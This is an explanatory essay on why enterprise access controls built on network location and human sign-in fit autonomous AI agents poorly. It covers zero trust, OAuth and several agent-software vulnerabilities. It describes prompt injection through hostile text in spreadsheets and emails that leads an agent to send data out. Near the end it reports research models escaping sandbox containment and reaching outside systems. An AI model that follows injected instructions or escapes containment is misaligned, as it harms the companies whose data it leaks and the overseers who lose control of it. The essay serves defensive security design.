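# Why enterprise security built on network location and human identity may fail for autonomous AI agents

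## How companies decide which requests to trust

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use which data and systems. Before a company's systems grant a request for payroll, email, source code or customer records, the company needs some evidence that the request can be trusted. For decades, companies relied mainly on which network the request came from and who had signed in.

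An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on other systems to reach a goal. It can run far from the company's offices and send requests while nobody watches, and text it reads along the way can change what it does. Several groups of security engineers and researchers argue that network location and human sign-in are therefore too weak a basis for trusting an agent's requests, and that agents need their own identities, permissions and checks. Their argument draws on a change in corporate security that began well before language models.

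### The basic terms

Suppose a sales employee asks a reporting agent to read the quarter's sales figures, draft a summary and email it to a manager. The agent has to use at least two systems, the sales database and the mail server. Neither has a record of the employee's conversation with the agent. Each receives only a network request, with data attached to prove that the sender is allowed to make it.

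Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. The employee authenticates every morning by typing a password and touching a small hardware key. The password and the key are credentials, which a requester presents to prove identity or permission. Machines have credentials too, often a certificate, which is a file in which an authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular machine.

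Authorization is a separate step that determines what an authenticated requester may do. The sales database can verify an employee's identity and still block that employee from changing last year's totals. Security engineers call the requester a principal, meaning a person, program or organisation that can hold permissions and be held accountable for a request. People disagree about whether an AI agent should count as a principal itself or only as a tool that a principal uses.

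To avoid asking for a password with every request, a sign-on service checks the employee's credentials once and issues an access token, a short piece of data that other services accept as proof of permission. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the employee gives the reporting agent a bearer token, the sales database receives the same proof from the agent as it would from the employee, so it can't use the token to distinguish them.

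A session is the period after sign-in during which services accept further requests without a new sign-in. The company checks at nine o'clock that the right person is at the keyboard and assumes at noon that this is still true, though it may be wrong.

Least privilege is the principle that a requester should have only the permissions its task needs. The reporting agent needs only to read one quarter's figures and send one message to one manager. It does not need to alter figures, open personnel files or write to addresses outside the company. The employee's account probably allows much more, because it has to cover everything the job may require over a year. An agent that uses that account gets all of its permissions.

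### From the firewall to zero trust

Companies came to rely on network location through the firewall, a device that sits between a company's network and the outside and lets through only approved kinds of traffic. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces its history through archives and interviews. By the late 1980s some organisations had tens of thousands of machines on their internal networks, running many different operating systems, and were connecting them to an internet that had just begun to look dangerous. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, slowed the whole internet. Most administrators could not manage to secure every machine separately, and guarding one boundary was easier. A 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, a body that oversees the internet's technical design, concluded that firewalls were more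 a reaction to the difficulty of configuring so many machines well than a solution to a security problem.

Under location-based trust, a company grants access because a request comes from a particular network, machine or place. Its sales database, for example, might answer queries from inside the office network and ignore the rest. An employee on the road first has to connect through a VPN, an encrypted connection that places a distant laptop on the internal network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this arrangement to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to what is inside. An intruder who takes over one machine behind the firewall can similarly move on to others, which security engineers call lateral movement.

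People who built firewalls knew that the network behind them remained vulnerable. Bill Cheswick, who had set up one of the early gateways at AT&T, warned in 1990 that the approach created "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". Spencer and Pizio point out that later critics repeated the phrase as if an earlier generation had wanted its networks that way. People now tell the same story about the model that replaced the firewall, so claims that its designers were naive deserve similar caution.

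By the early 2000s, the boundary of a company's network had become hard to find. Paul Simmonds, who ran security at several large firms, later told Spencer and Pizio that AstraZeneca had 137,000 active network addresses inside its perimeter and some 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. Oil companies had staff working on other companies' premises and contractors who needed access to internal systems. Being inside the perimeter was no longer a good reason to trust someone. Simmonds and other security chiefs, from firms such as BP, Royal Mail and Standard Chartered, formed a pressure group called the Jericho Forum to make this point. According to Howells, in *World without frontiers*, they had been meeting informally since the summer of 2003 and officially founded the group in January 2004.

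The Jericho Forum called this change de-perimeterisation. In eleven "commandments" dated May 2007, it held that an asset is easier to protect the closer the protection is to it, and that every device should be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. Firewalls could stay as basic protection. The Forum closed in November 2013 on the ground that its work was finished. Announcing the closure, Dobson and Hietala (2013) wrote that de-perimeterisation had become an established fact. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had called the idea zero trust in 2010, with a footnote crediting the Forum. Under zero trust, network location alone is not enough to establish trust, and access to each resource must be justified separately.

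Google's BeyondCorp project was the best-known early implementation of the model. In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its internal systems that became known as Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. According to BeyondCorp's website, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, the attack led Google to start rethinking how employees and their devices reach internal applications.

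In December 2014, Ward and Beyer described Google's ongoing move of its internal applications onto the public internet, behind a gateway. Google no longer treated its office network as special. A laptop in a Google building joined a network that offered little more than an internet connection and a few basic services. Access depended on the device and the user, regardless of location.

Ward and Beyer describe what happens when an engineer opens a code review application. The request goes first to the gateway, where the laptop presents a certificate. Google issues these certificates only to devices that it manages and lists in an inventory. The gateway does not yet recognise the user, so it redirects the engineer to the sign-on service, which checks a primary credential and a second factor and issues a short-lived token. An access control engine then applies the application's rules. It confirms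 that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the device is in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. The engine repeats these checks on every request.

Trust levels can change from day to day. A laptop that lacks a recent operating-system update may drop to a lower trust level, and because the user database takes its data from the personnel department, an engineer who moves to another job loses the old job's access. Being on the right network is no longer enough to get access, but location still matters. A user who connects from a new place may get a different trust level, and the engine can enforce location rules for applications that need them.

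### What the NIST standard asks for

The standard definition of zero trust comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance is used by companies and governments in many countries. Its *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which practitioners mostly call SP 800-207, lists seven tenets and presents them as ideals that an organisation may not fully reach. Three of them matter most for agents.

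One tenet is that a request from the company's own network must meet the same security requirements as a request from anywhere else. If the employee in the sales department asks for the quarter's figures from a desk at headquarters, the database should require the same proof as it would if the request came from a hotel.

Another tenet is that a company should grant access to each resource per session. The company evaluates the requester before granting access, grants only the privileges the task needs, and does not let permission for one resource carry over to another, so access to the sales database does not bring access to the mail server. The evaluation may have happened only "sometime recently" rather than directly before the transaction. But the document also defines zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions" and warns against assuming that every request after a successful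 login is equally valid. A company could therefore cite the text to support checking either each sign-in or each action. The difference is small for a person who opens a dozen files in a morning but could be large for software that opens thousands.

The third relevant tenet makes policy dynamic, so the decision should depend on current conditions as well as a fixed list of who may open what. Rose and colleagues mention the device's software version, the time of the request, network location, earlier behaviour, departures from usual patterns, and reports of attacks in progress. An employee who may read the sales figures at 10 a.m. on an up-to-date laptop might be refused at 3 a.m. on an old one. A related tenet allows the company to make users authenticate again during a session, for instance when they ask for a new resource or start to behave oddly.

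Two components put such rules into practice. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. In the sales example, the enforcement point would be a gateway in front of the database. It holds the query and sends the details to the decision point, which checks the company's rules, its records about the employee and the state of the laptop, then allows or refuses the request.

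Rose and colleagues use the term "implicit trust zone" for the area behind each enforcement point, where everyone is trusted to the level that the last check established. In their airport example, the zone is the boarding area. All passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix with employees and aircrew, and everyone there is considered trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people once they are past it, so Rose and colleagues want the zone to be as small as possible, which means moving the checks closer to whatever they protect.

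An office network behind a firewall is like one large airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint is trusted. BeyondCorp shrank that trusted zone to a single application, and sometimes to part of one, since its engine could require more of someone updating a bug report than of someone only reading it. Some trusted zone always remains, however. Once the reporting agent has the mail server's permission to send messages in the employee's name, the server's access check does not ensure that the message goes to the manager.

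### How an AI agent differs from a script

Companies automated reports long before they had language models. A script for a sales summary might run at six every Monday, send a fixed query to the database, put the totals into a template and email the result to a fixed address. The script can contain errors, but it follows only the steps its programmer wrote, so an administrator can read it beforehand and grant only the few permissions it uses.

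The reporting agent starts from a goal in ordinary language, and its model chooses each step based on the results of the previous one. It may query the database, find that one region's numbers are missing, search the shared folders for a spreadsheet, and open an email thread that explains the gap before it starts writing. The same request may lead to different steps on another day. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes enterprise agents as generating their execution plans as they go, without continuous human supervision.

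This makes least privilege harder to apply. An administrator can read the script to list the permissions it needs, but can't do the same for the agent. If the agent can access only the sales database, it has to stop when it reaches the missing region. If it can access every shared folder, it can open many files unrelated to sales.

Outsiders can also manipulate an agent by placing text in material it reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This is called prompt injection. For example, an outsider could add a line to that spreadsheet instructing the agent to copy the figures to an outside address.

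### Two claims and four premises

Writers on agent security often combine two claims that should be considered separately. The first, which zero trust already accepted, is that network location is poor evidence that a request can be trusted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises zero trust as replacing location with verified identity as the basis of access, so a company that has made this change already has reason to disregard where an agent runs. The claim still has some practical importance because many companies have not finished the change. Rose and colleagues expected most companies to use a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences while they modernised.

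The second claim, which is newer and easier to dispute, is that controls that no longer rely on network location still assume a human requester. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) makes this claim broadly, stating that traditional identity systems are inadequate for agents because they were built for human users and monolithic applications. In *Beyond Zero* (2026), Valente and Zalewski, two members of Alphabet's own security group, list human requesters and human speed among the assumptions behind BeyondCorp.

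The 2014 design largely supports them. Its user database followed the personnel department's records, its groups followed job categories, and its sign-on service prompted users for a second factor. Later guidance describes users similarly. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practical guide to applying SP 800-207, describes the purpose as letting a "hybrid workforce" and partners reach resources from anywhere, on any device.

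The claim about human requesters applies less well to SP 800-207 itself. Rose and colleagues write of "subjects" rather than users, and the term includes applications and other non-human entities that request information. The tenets don't exclude agents. However, the document's discussion of AI and other software agents covers only those that help administer security, and it calls their authentication an "open issue". It also warns that an attacker might trick such an agent into doing something the attacker has no right to do. NIST took up the wider question of agent identity and authorization in February 2026 in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The claim therefore applies much better to the controls that companies have built and bought than to the principles of zero trust, which were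 general enough to cover software from the start.

With the two claims apart, the argument against relying on location and human identity comes down to four premises.

1. Network location is weak evidence about an agent. The reporting agent may run in a cloud provider's data centre, and the address that its query comes from does not establish which agent it is or for whom it works.
2. Sign-in and consent presuppose a person. Somebody has to touch the hardware key, and somebody has to read the screen that asks for permission and understand what it would allow.
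3. Review and revocation presuppose human speed. A security team that goes through yesterday's logs, or cuts off an account after a complaint, can limit the harm because one person can do only so much in the meantime.
4. A valid identity does not show that an action is proper. The reporting agent can hold genuine credentials, issued to it in good order, and still send the figures to the wrong place.

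The conclusion is that a company that uses network location and human sign-in to decide which requests to trust will sometimes let an agent do things that nobody with authority wanted. Each premise supports this conclusion independently and concerns a different control, so one can be weak, or true only of badly run companies, without weakening the others.

Better credentials for agents could do much to answer the objections about location and sign-in, but they would do much less about improper actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that an agent can pass every check in zero trust as companies now deploy it, which focuses on who is asking and in what context, and still depart from its task after hostile text has hijacked it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) likewise distinguishes establishing who is acting from deciding whether that actor should perform a particular operation at that moment.

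Human users also pose this difficulty. SP 800-207 acknowledges that a malicious insider with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account allows. An agent, however, may go wrong even when no one in the company is malicious. If an employee asks for an ordinary summary and the agent then tries to send an email with valid credentials, the mail server cannot check whether the employee intended that message.

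## What network location can and cannot show about an agent

A network request carries a source address, which the receiving system uses to reply. The address identifies a point on a network, such as an office connection or a rented server, but not the person or program using it. A company whose sales database accepts queries only from office addresses is relying on other facts that are usually true of requests from those addresses.

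### What an inside address stood for

In an office of the early 1990s, someone normally had to plug a computer into a wall socket to get an address on the company's internal network, so that person had probably passed a receptionist or a locked door. The computer was probably one the company had bought and set up. The person was probably an employee with a salary to lose, which made hostile intent unlikely. An administrator who trusted inside addresses was therefore guessing that someone had admitted the person, that the company managed the device, and that the person meant no harm.

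These guesses were often right because of locks, purchasing rules and employment contracts. The address was only a convenient sign that all of these had applied, and it became less reliable once contractors and remote staff joined internal networks.

Some of what network location suggests about an employee doesn't apply to an agent, because nobody let the agent into a building and it has no salary to lose. Location is also a weaker guide to an agent's intent. An employee who means no harm will almost certainly still mean none an hour later, but an agent's behaviour can change with the next document it reads.

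### Agents in three places

Suppose the reporting agent runs in a vendor's cloud. Its query reaches the sales database from an address that belongs to the vendor or to a cloud provider that rents servers to the vendor. If the vendor publishes a list of addresses that only it uses, the company can conclude that the query came from the vendor's systems. But the vendor may use the same addresses for all its customers' agents, and then the company can't tell which agent sent the query or which employee wanted it. If the vendor can name only the cloud provider's general range, the address shows very little about who sent the query, because anyone who rents a server from that provider can get an address in the range.

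The guess about the device is most reliable when the agent runs on an employee's laptop. The company can confirm that it manages the laptop by checking a certificate, as Google did in BeyondCorp, without using the address. But the employee's browser, the agent and often everything else on the laptop share the same address and certificate. The employee may also be away from the laptop when the agent sends its query.

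Some developers of agent software already treat an agent as untrusted even when it runs on its owner's computer. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in a guard meant to stop the model from changing OpenClaw's saved settings. It rates the flaw as high severity, even though only the owner could reach the vulnerable function, because under OpenClaw's security model the agent "is not a trusted principal".

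The third place is a container in the company's own network. A container is a packaged program that runs separately from others on a shared machine. The company owns the machine, chose the software and controls the wiring. If only the company's deployment system can start containers on that network, an internal address is fair evidence that the company installed the program, but it doesn't show where the program's instructions came from.

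Suppose the reporting agent, while looking for a missing sales figure, opens a customer's email that the firewall let in as ordinary mail. If the email contains a successful prompt injection, the resulting query reaches the database from an inside address, just as a legitimate query would. The sender can therefore cause that query by writing something the agent will read, without taking over a machine behind the firewall.

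Valente and Zalewski describe a hypothetical case in which an agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports, tries to open a sensitive strategy document. The person who prompted it is also allowed to read sales reports, and both have valid certificates from an authorised machine, so a BeyondCorp check allows the request. Even good evidence about the machine doesn't help here, because the request does come from an authorised machine.

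Someone else can also choose where a machine inside the network connects. According to OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf*, some of OpenClaw's tools accepted a destination address from the caller without checking it, so a caller could make the host try to connect to other services on the same machine. Usually only authenticated operators or trusted automation could call these tools, which limited the danger. But the connection would have come from the same machine as the receiving service, whoever chose the destination.

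### Where companies still rely on location

Companies that have adopted zero trust still use location rules. Okta, which sells sign-in and access-control software, describes several of its own in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Its employees can open Salesforce, a service for customer records, only through the company VPN, whose traffic leaves from a fixed set of addresses. Okta's products also let customers restrict sign-in to chosen "network zones". For access by programs, Okta expects its suppliers to support address allowlists, which limit the addresses from which a service will accept requests.

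These rules make sense for people. In the vast majority of the account takeovers Okta's researchers studied, the attacker used stolen credentials from a network location that was unusual for the real user. Okta also warns that a location rule at the sign-on service doesn't cover accounts that can sign in to an application directly, so it wants each application to enforce its own location list.

Okta calls its approach to machine access an application of zero trust. The company assumes that attackers will eventually find any key or token, and it wants each one to work only in a specific, known context. This is compatible with the NIST standard because the network address is required in addition to a valid token. Letting the right address replace another check would be a problem.

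### Trusting the same machine

A program can send network requests to another program on the same computer through a loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1. Because this traffic never leaves the machine, a developer may decide not to require a password, assuming that anyone who can connect must already be using the owner's computer.

A flaw in OpenClaw shows that a connection's local address doesn't establish where a message came from. OpenClaw's gateway passes messages from chat services to the agent, and an optional plugin called BlueBubbles handles iMessage. OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026) explains that versions before 2026.2.12 treated every loopback connection to this plugin as authenticated, even when the owner had set a password. Some owners had placed a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside traffic and forwards it, in front of the gateway. The proxy typically connects over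 loopback, so strangers' messages arrived from a local address and the plugin accepted them without the password.

A stranger who could reach the proxy could therefore insert fake messages into the agent's incoming chat. The developers fixed this by removing the loopback exemption and requiring the password from everyone. They also planned a safeguard that would treat any request carrying forwarding information as having come through a proxy and refuse it if it lacked the password. The flaw affected only owners who had turned the plugin on and exposed it through a proxy. The advisory rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.2 on the next.

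Loopback can mislead even without a proxy, because a web page open in the owner's browser can send requests from the owner's machine. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's gateway exempted local connections from its limit on wrong passwords and let some of them pair with it silently. A hostile page could exploit both, but only if the owner opened it and had chosen a guessable password. In version 2026.2.25, the developers applied the limit to browser connections, checked which site each one came from, and stopped them from pairing silently.

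Other agent tools and later versions of OpenClaw have had related flaws. MCP Inspector is a tool for testing servers that connect language models to data and other software. Before version 0.14.1, its proxy would launch commands without authenticating the client that requested them. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.4. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) listed another OpenClaw flaw, in which a program on the same machine could forge the identity information that the gateway expected only from its trusted proxy.

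Software bugs like these can affect any local service, with or without a language model. The OpenClaw gateway was also designed for local use by a trusted operator, so its advisories are poor evidence of how often large companies make the same mistake. The bugs matter here because an agent's local service can often run commands or deliver instructions. If the service trusts the wrong connection, a stranger may gain whatever access the owner gave the agent.

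### The Salesloft Drift theft

The best evidence in favour of location rules comes from a theft in August 2025. Salesloft, a software company, sells Drift, a marketing tool with an AI chat agent. Drift used access tokens to connect to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the theft, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that a group Google calls UNC6395 used stolen tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

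Okta was a Drift customer too. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company's logs showed attempts to use a stolen Drift token on one of its Salesforce accounts. Its chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that there had been a "short burst of attempts". They failed because the connection came from an address that Okta had not authorised. Okta called its restriction on addresses the most important control in preventing a breach.

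Google's account confirms the theft but doesn't mention Okta, so Okta is the only source for the claim that the address rule stopped the token. The thieves' addresses are consistent with that claim, though. Of the 20 that Larsen and colleagues list, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and the other two belonged to the cloud hosts Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean. An allowlist limited to Drift's own addresses would have blocked the Tor traffic. Okta also had no obvious commercial reason to credit this Salesforce feature over the products it promotes in the same post.

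The case counts against a broad version of the first premise, because location can be better evidence about software than about people. A salesperson may connect from home, an airport and a customer's office in one day. Okta points out that a hosted program typically connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses, and Salesloft had declared Drift's range before the theft. Okta says its controls protected it again a few months later, when thieves took tokens from another supplier, Gainsight.

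But people carried out the Drift theft from servers they chose, using stolen tokens. Google's and Okta's accounts do not suggest that Drift's AI agent decided to export anything. The allowlist had to distinguish a thief from the real client, which is a different problem from detecting that the real client is misbehaving.

Suppose the real Drift service sends 999 of every 1,000 requests from its declared addresses, while thieves send only 10 of every 1,000 from those addresses. A thief's request is then 990 times as likely as a genuine one to come from outside the list, so an outside address is strong evidence of theft. Now suppose hostile text has hijacked the real service. The service still sends 999 of every 1,000 requests from its declared addresses, so the address provides no evidence of the hijacking.

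An allowlist also works only if the supplier declares its addresses and the service that holds the data can enforce the list. Okta says that many online services lack this feature, and CyberScoop describes the setup as manual and often laborious. Okta also recommends binding each token to a cryptographic key held by the client that requested it. A thief who has the token without the key then can't use it from any address, including one at the same cloud host. The key identifies the client more directly than an address does, but a hijacked agent would still pass the check because it has the key.

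### Limiting where an agent can reach

Besides using location to decide whether to accept a request, a company can use its network to limit where an agent's requests can go, which is called network isolation. It might put the reporting agent in a container that can connect only to the sales database and the mail server. If malicious instructions in a spreadsheet then cause the agent to try to upload the figures to an outside website, the connection fails. This works even if the company knows nothing about the agent's intentions.

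Developers often configure a local service to accept only loopback connections, which keeps other computers from contacting it directly. But this setting is a bad reason to trust the connections the service does accept. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317*, an entry on another OpenClaw flaw, notes that the setting reduces remote exposure but doesn't prevent requests that a hostile website starts in the owner's browser. It is still worth having, provided the service also authenticates whoever connects.

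OpenAI's training of its most advanced models is a large-scale example of isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists sandbox containment as the approach for the research stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

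IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI is willing to restrict internet access even though it is useful for teaching models to browse, because it would also give a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect systems beyond the company's control. OpenAI wants the boundary to hold even when an agent makes sustained, sophisticated attempts to get through it. This is nearly the opposite of trusting an agent because it is inside the network. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI is strengthening controls within its network, so that an attacker who compromises one workload doesn't automatically gain wider access.

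Isolation can also fail. OpenAI tightened its controls after a research model escaped containment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September another model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. IANS reports that when the company then tested its boundaries, it found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. 日本時事新聞 writes that OpenAI learned from the July incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and that the company now monitors all use of frontier models in research.

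For most companies, the larger difficulty is that a useful agent needs connections. OpenAI faces this problem when its employees start using a new model for real work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI describes this as a large shift in risk, and from then on it relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour, system safeguards and monitoring. A reporting agent in an ordinary sales department is already at this stage. It must be able to reach the mail server, and a network rule that allows this doesn't control who receives its messages.

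### Which uses of location survive

A service can still use a network address as a reason to refuse access. If a hosted agent has a small, stable set of addresses, the service can reject the agent's token from anywhere else, with little disruption to legitimate work once the list exists. But a service should never grant access based on the address alone, whether it is a loopback address or one on an office network.

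Location also helps detect unusual access, which Okta notes is much easier to spot when a program normally connects from a stable place. Using a familiar location to relax other checks is riskier. Valente and Zalewski suggest that a system might skip a security-key touch when the same person appears at the same hour in the same location. That is reasonable for a person, since a thief would have trouble matching all three. But an agent in a company container always runs in the same place, even when it is following instructions in a hostile email, so its familiar location is no reason to check its actions less.

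Among existing enterprise security controls, network isolation loses the least effectiveness with autonomous agents because it doesn't depend on the agent being trustworthy. A company can use it to block every connection a task doesn't need, but it must still decide what the agent may do over the remaining connections.

The first premise is therefore right about permission but too strong about origin. A network address can be good evidence of which company's systems sent a request, particularly when a vendor declares its address range in advance. It is much weaker evidence of which agent sent the request or on whose behalf, and almost no evidence of whether the agent should be making it.

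## The human operator that access controls assume

A company that stops trusting network addresses has to rely more on sign-in to establish who is behind a request. The second premise is that sign-in and the controls around it work only when a person is behind the request. These controls depend on several different assumptions about people, and agents violate some of these assumptions much more than others. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that passwords, biometrics and single sign-on have "collapsed" because of agents.

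### Eight assumptions about the user

The table lists eight such facts, a control that depends on each, and how an unsupervised agent affects each assumption.

| What the control assumes | Control that depends on it | Effect of an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is there to answer a prompt | Second factor at sign-in | Breaks it |
| Someone reads a screen and agrees when access begins | OAuth consent | Strains it |
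| One person uses each browser session | Single sign-on | Breaks it if the agent operates the browser |
| The user has one body, in one place | "Impossible travel" alerts | Breaks it |
| The user has steady habits | Alerts on unusual behaviour | Strains it |
| The user has a job with known duties | Permissions by role | Leaves it intact for a narrow agent, strains it for a general assistant |
| The user has an employment record | Automatic removal of access | Breaks it until the company keeps a similar record for agents |
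| The user fears punishment | Rules and audit logs | Breaks it for the agent, leaves it intact for the agent's owner |

The sales employee can touch the hardware key at 9 a.m. and let the reporting agent use the session that follows. If the agent starts a job at 3 a.m., after the session has expired, nobody is there to touch the key. The company then has to delay the job or give the agent a credential that needs no touch. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that a software agent might need only an API key, a fixed string that works like a password for programs, where a person would need a second factor. Someone who steals the API key can also use it without a second factor.

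After a user signs in to a website, the browser keeps a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with every later request so that the site recognises the user. Some agents operate a browser by clicking and typing as a person would, and the site receives the same cookie whether the employee or the agent is clicking. South (2025) considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards.

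An "impossible travel" alert goes off when one account appears in two places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them in time. Suppose an employee signs in from Madrid at 9:00 and the reporting agent uses the same account from a data centre in Virginia at 9:05. The account seems to have travelled about 6,000 kilometres in five minutes, so the alert goes off even though nothing is wrong. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one agent identity can also run as hundreds of simultaneous copies, all presenting the same credential. The alert is useless for such an account, although a list of the addresses the agent normally uses can partly replace it.

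Normal habits are harder to define for agents. In *The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela contrasts people, who keep schedules, with service accounts, which belong to programs and are even more predictable. Service accounts usually have one function, one timing pattern and a small set of calls from consistent addresses. Agents fit neither pattern. The reporting agent might run one query this week and open 300 shared files next week because a region's figures are missing, and both could be legitimate. Valenzuela still recommends recording each agent's normal volume, timing, destinations and sequence of calls, and watching for departures. Destinations are probably the most useful of these, since an agent that varies its steps may still have no reason to contact a new outside address.

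The assumption that access can be assigned by role suits agents better than the other assumptions do. A company gives a salesperson the permissions of the sales role because the job has known duties. An agent that only writes quarterly summaries has fewer duties than any employee, so a role can fit the agent more closely than it would fit a person. But a general assistant that helps with sales one day and hiring the next has no fixed set of duties, and a role broad enough for all its work gives it far more permissions than any one task needs.

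Many companies remove access automatically when someone leaves. South describes the usual mechanism, a protocol called SCIM that updates accounts to match the personnel department's records. An agent has no personnel record, so it can keep its access after it is no longer needed. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure, and Shadow Access*, reports that 7.5% of machine identities in cloud systems were between five and ten years old, while the median employee stays in a job for 3.9 years. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, fewer than a quarter of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. The problem is largely one of record-keeping, and a draft extension to SCIM would give each agent its own entry, with a named owner, so that a company could delete the entry as it would a former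 employee's.

The threat of punishment deters employees partly because audit logs record who did what. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, but the person who set it up does, so some deterrence remains if the log shows that an agent acted and whose agent it was. South writes that companies often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it. The user may then be blamed for an email that the agent chose to send.

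### Consent and single sign-on

Consent is the only assumption that a technical standard sets out as a sequence of steps. OAuth 2.0 is the most common way to give one application limited access to data held by another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that an outside application used to need the user's password, which gave it access to everything the user could reach. With OAuth, a user can let a printing service fetch photos from a photo site without giving it the password. The printing service gets an access token with a scope, which is the set of operations and resources the token permits.

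For the reporting agent, the usual OAuth flow would go like this:

1. The agent sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, along with the scope it wants.
2. The server authenticates the employee and asks whether to allow the access.
3. If the employee agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent with a code. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
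4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token.

The second step needs a person at a browser. The first step is also awkward for an agent, which must name its scope before it has chosen its actions. If it asks for too little, it will have to interrupt the employee later, and if it asks for everything it might need, the employee approves far more than the task turns out to require.

The flow also covers only one step of delegation, from the employee to one application. Suppose the reporting agent delegates the charts to a second agent. Hardt's framework has roles for the owner of the data, the application, the authorization server and the service that holds the data, but none for another agent that the application brings in. The first agent can share its own bearer token, but then the database can't tell the two agents apart. Alternatively, the employee can repeat the consent flow for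 the second agent. Later extensions, including tokens that name both the user and the agent, are meant to fill this gap.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth assumes a person consents while the access is happening. That is true of this flow, but Hardt defined others. In the "client credentials" grant, a program authenticates as itself and no user takes part. A refresh token lets an application obtain new access tokens after the user has closed the browser. South makes a narrower judgement that fits the standard better, which is that OAuth works well when an agent serves a user who is present and stays within one company's systems, but may fall short when the agent works hours later, across organisations, or for several people at once. For late approvals, South recommends a newer protocol called CIBA, which sends the approval request to the user's phone while the agent carries on with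 other work. The user still has to answer, but doesn't have to be at the same screen.

SAML, an older standard, lets employees sign in once and then open many web applications. When an employee opens one of these applications, it redirects the browser to the company's sign-on service. That service authenticates the employee, or accepts an existing session, and returns a signed statement through the browser. The application then starts its own session. In its specification, OASIS (2005) assumes that the user has "a standard commercial browser". An agent that calls the application from a server has no browser to redirect.

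Otsuka and colleagues therefore rate SAML as architecturally incompatible with agents. This is fair for browser sign-on, which is what most companies use SAML for. But it is too harsh on the standard as a whole, because OASIS also defined a sign-on profile for other client software and described how messages between programs could carry SAML statements.

### People and agents compared

Otsuka and colleagues trace these difficulties to four differences between a person and an agent.

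The first is substrate, or what the identity consists of. A person has a living body, while an agent consists of model weights, a system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it) and credentials, all of which someone can change. People and agents also differ in persistence. A person continues across time and settings. An agent's underlying model continues too, but its working context resets often, and a configuration change affects it more than an equivalent change would affect a person.

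Verifying an identity depends on having something stable to check. A person's fingerprints and face stay much the same, but an agent has no stable behaviour to check, because the same input can produce different outputs and someone may reconfigure the agent between enrolment and action. People and agents also differ in legal standing. The law gives people rights in their own identity, whereas an agent has no legal personhood and takes its authority from a person or an organisation.

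Otsuka and colleagues infer from this that identity systems for agents must be built from first principles rather than by extending the ones for people. The comparison of verifiability doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it compares a person's body with an agent's behaviour. A fingerprint doesn't predict what an employee will do after signing in, and employees also respond differently to the same email on different days. Most company sign-in checks a password and a key, not a body, and a program can hold a key too.

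Their review of the technology is also more encouraging than their conclusion. They rate workload identity, a credential issued to a running program after checks on the program and its machine, as ready for production, and note that the payments company Block already uses it with OAuth. The gaps they find are mostly in tracing authority through a chain of agents and predicting what an agent will do next.

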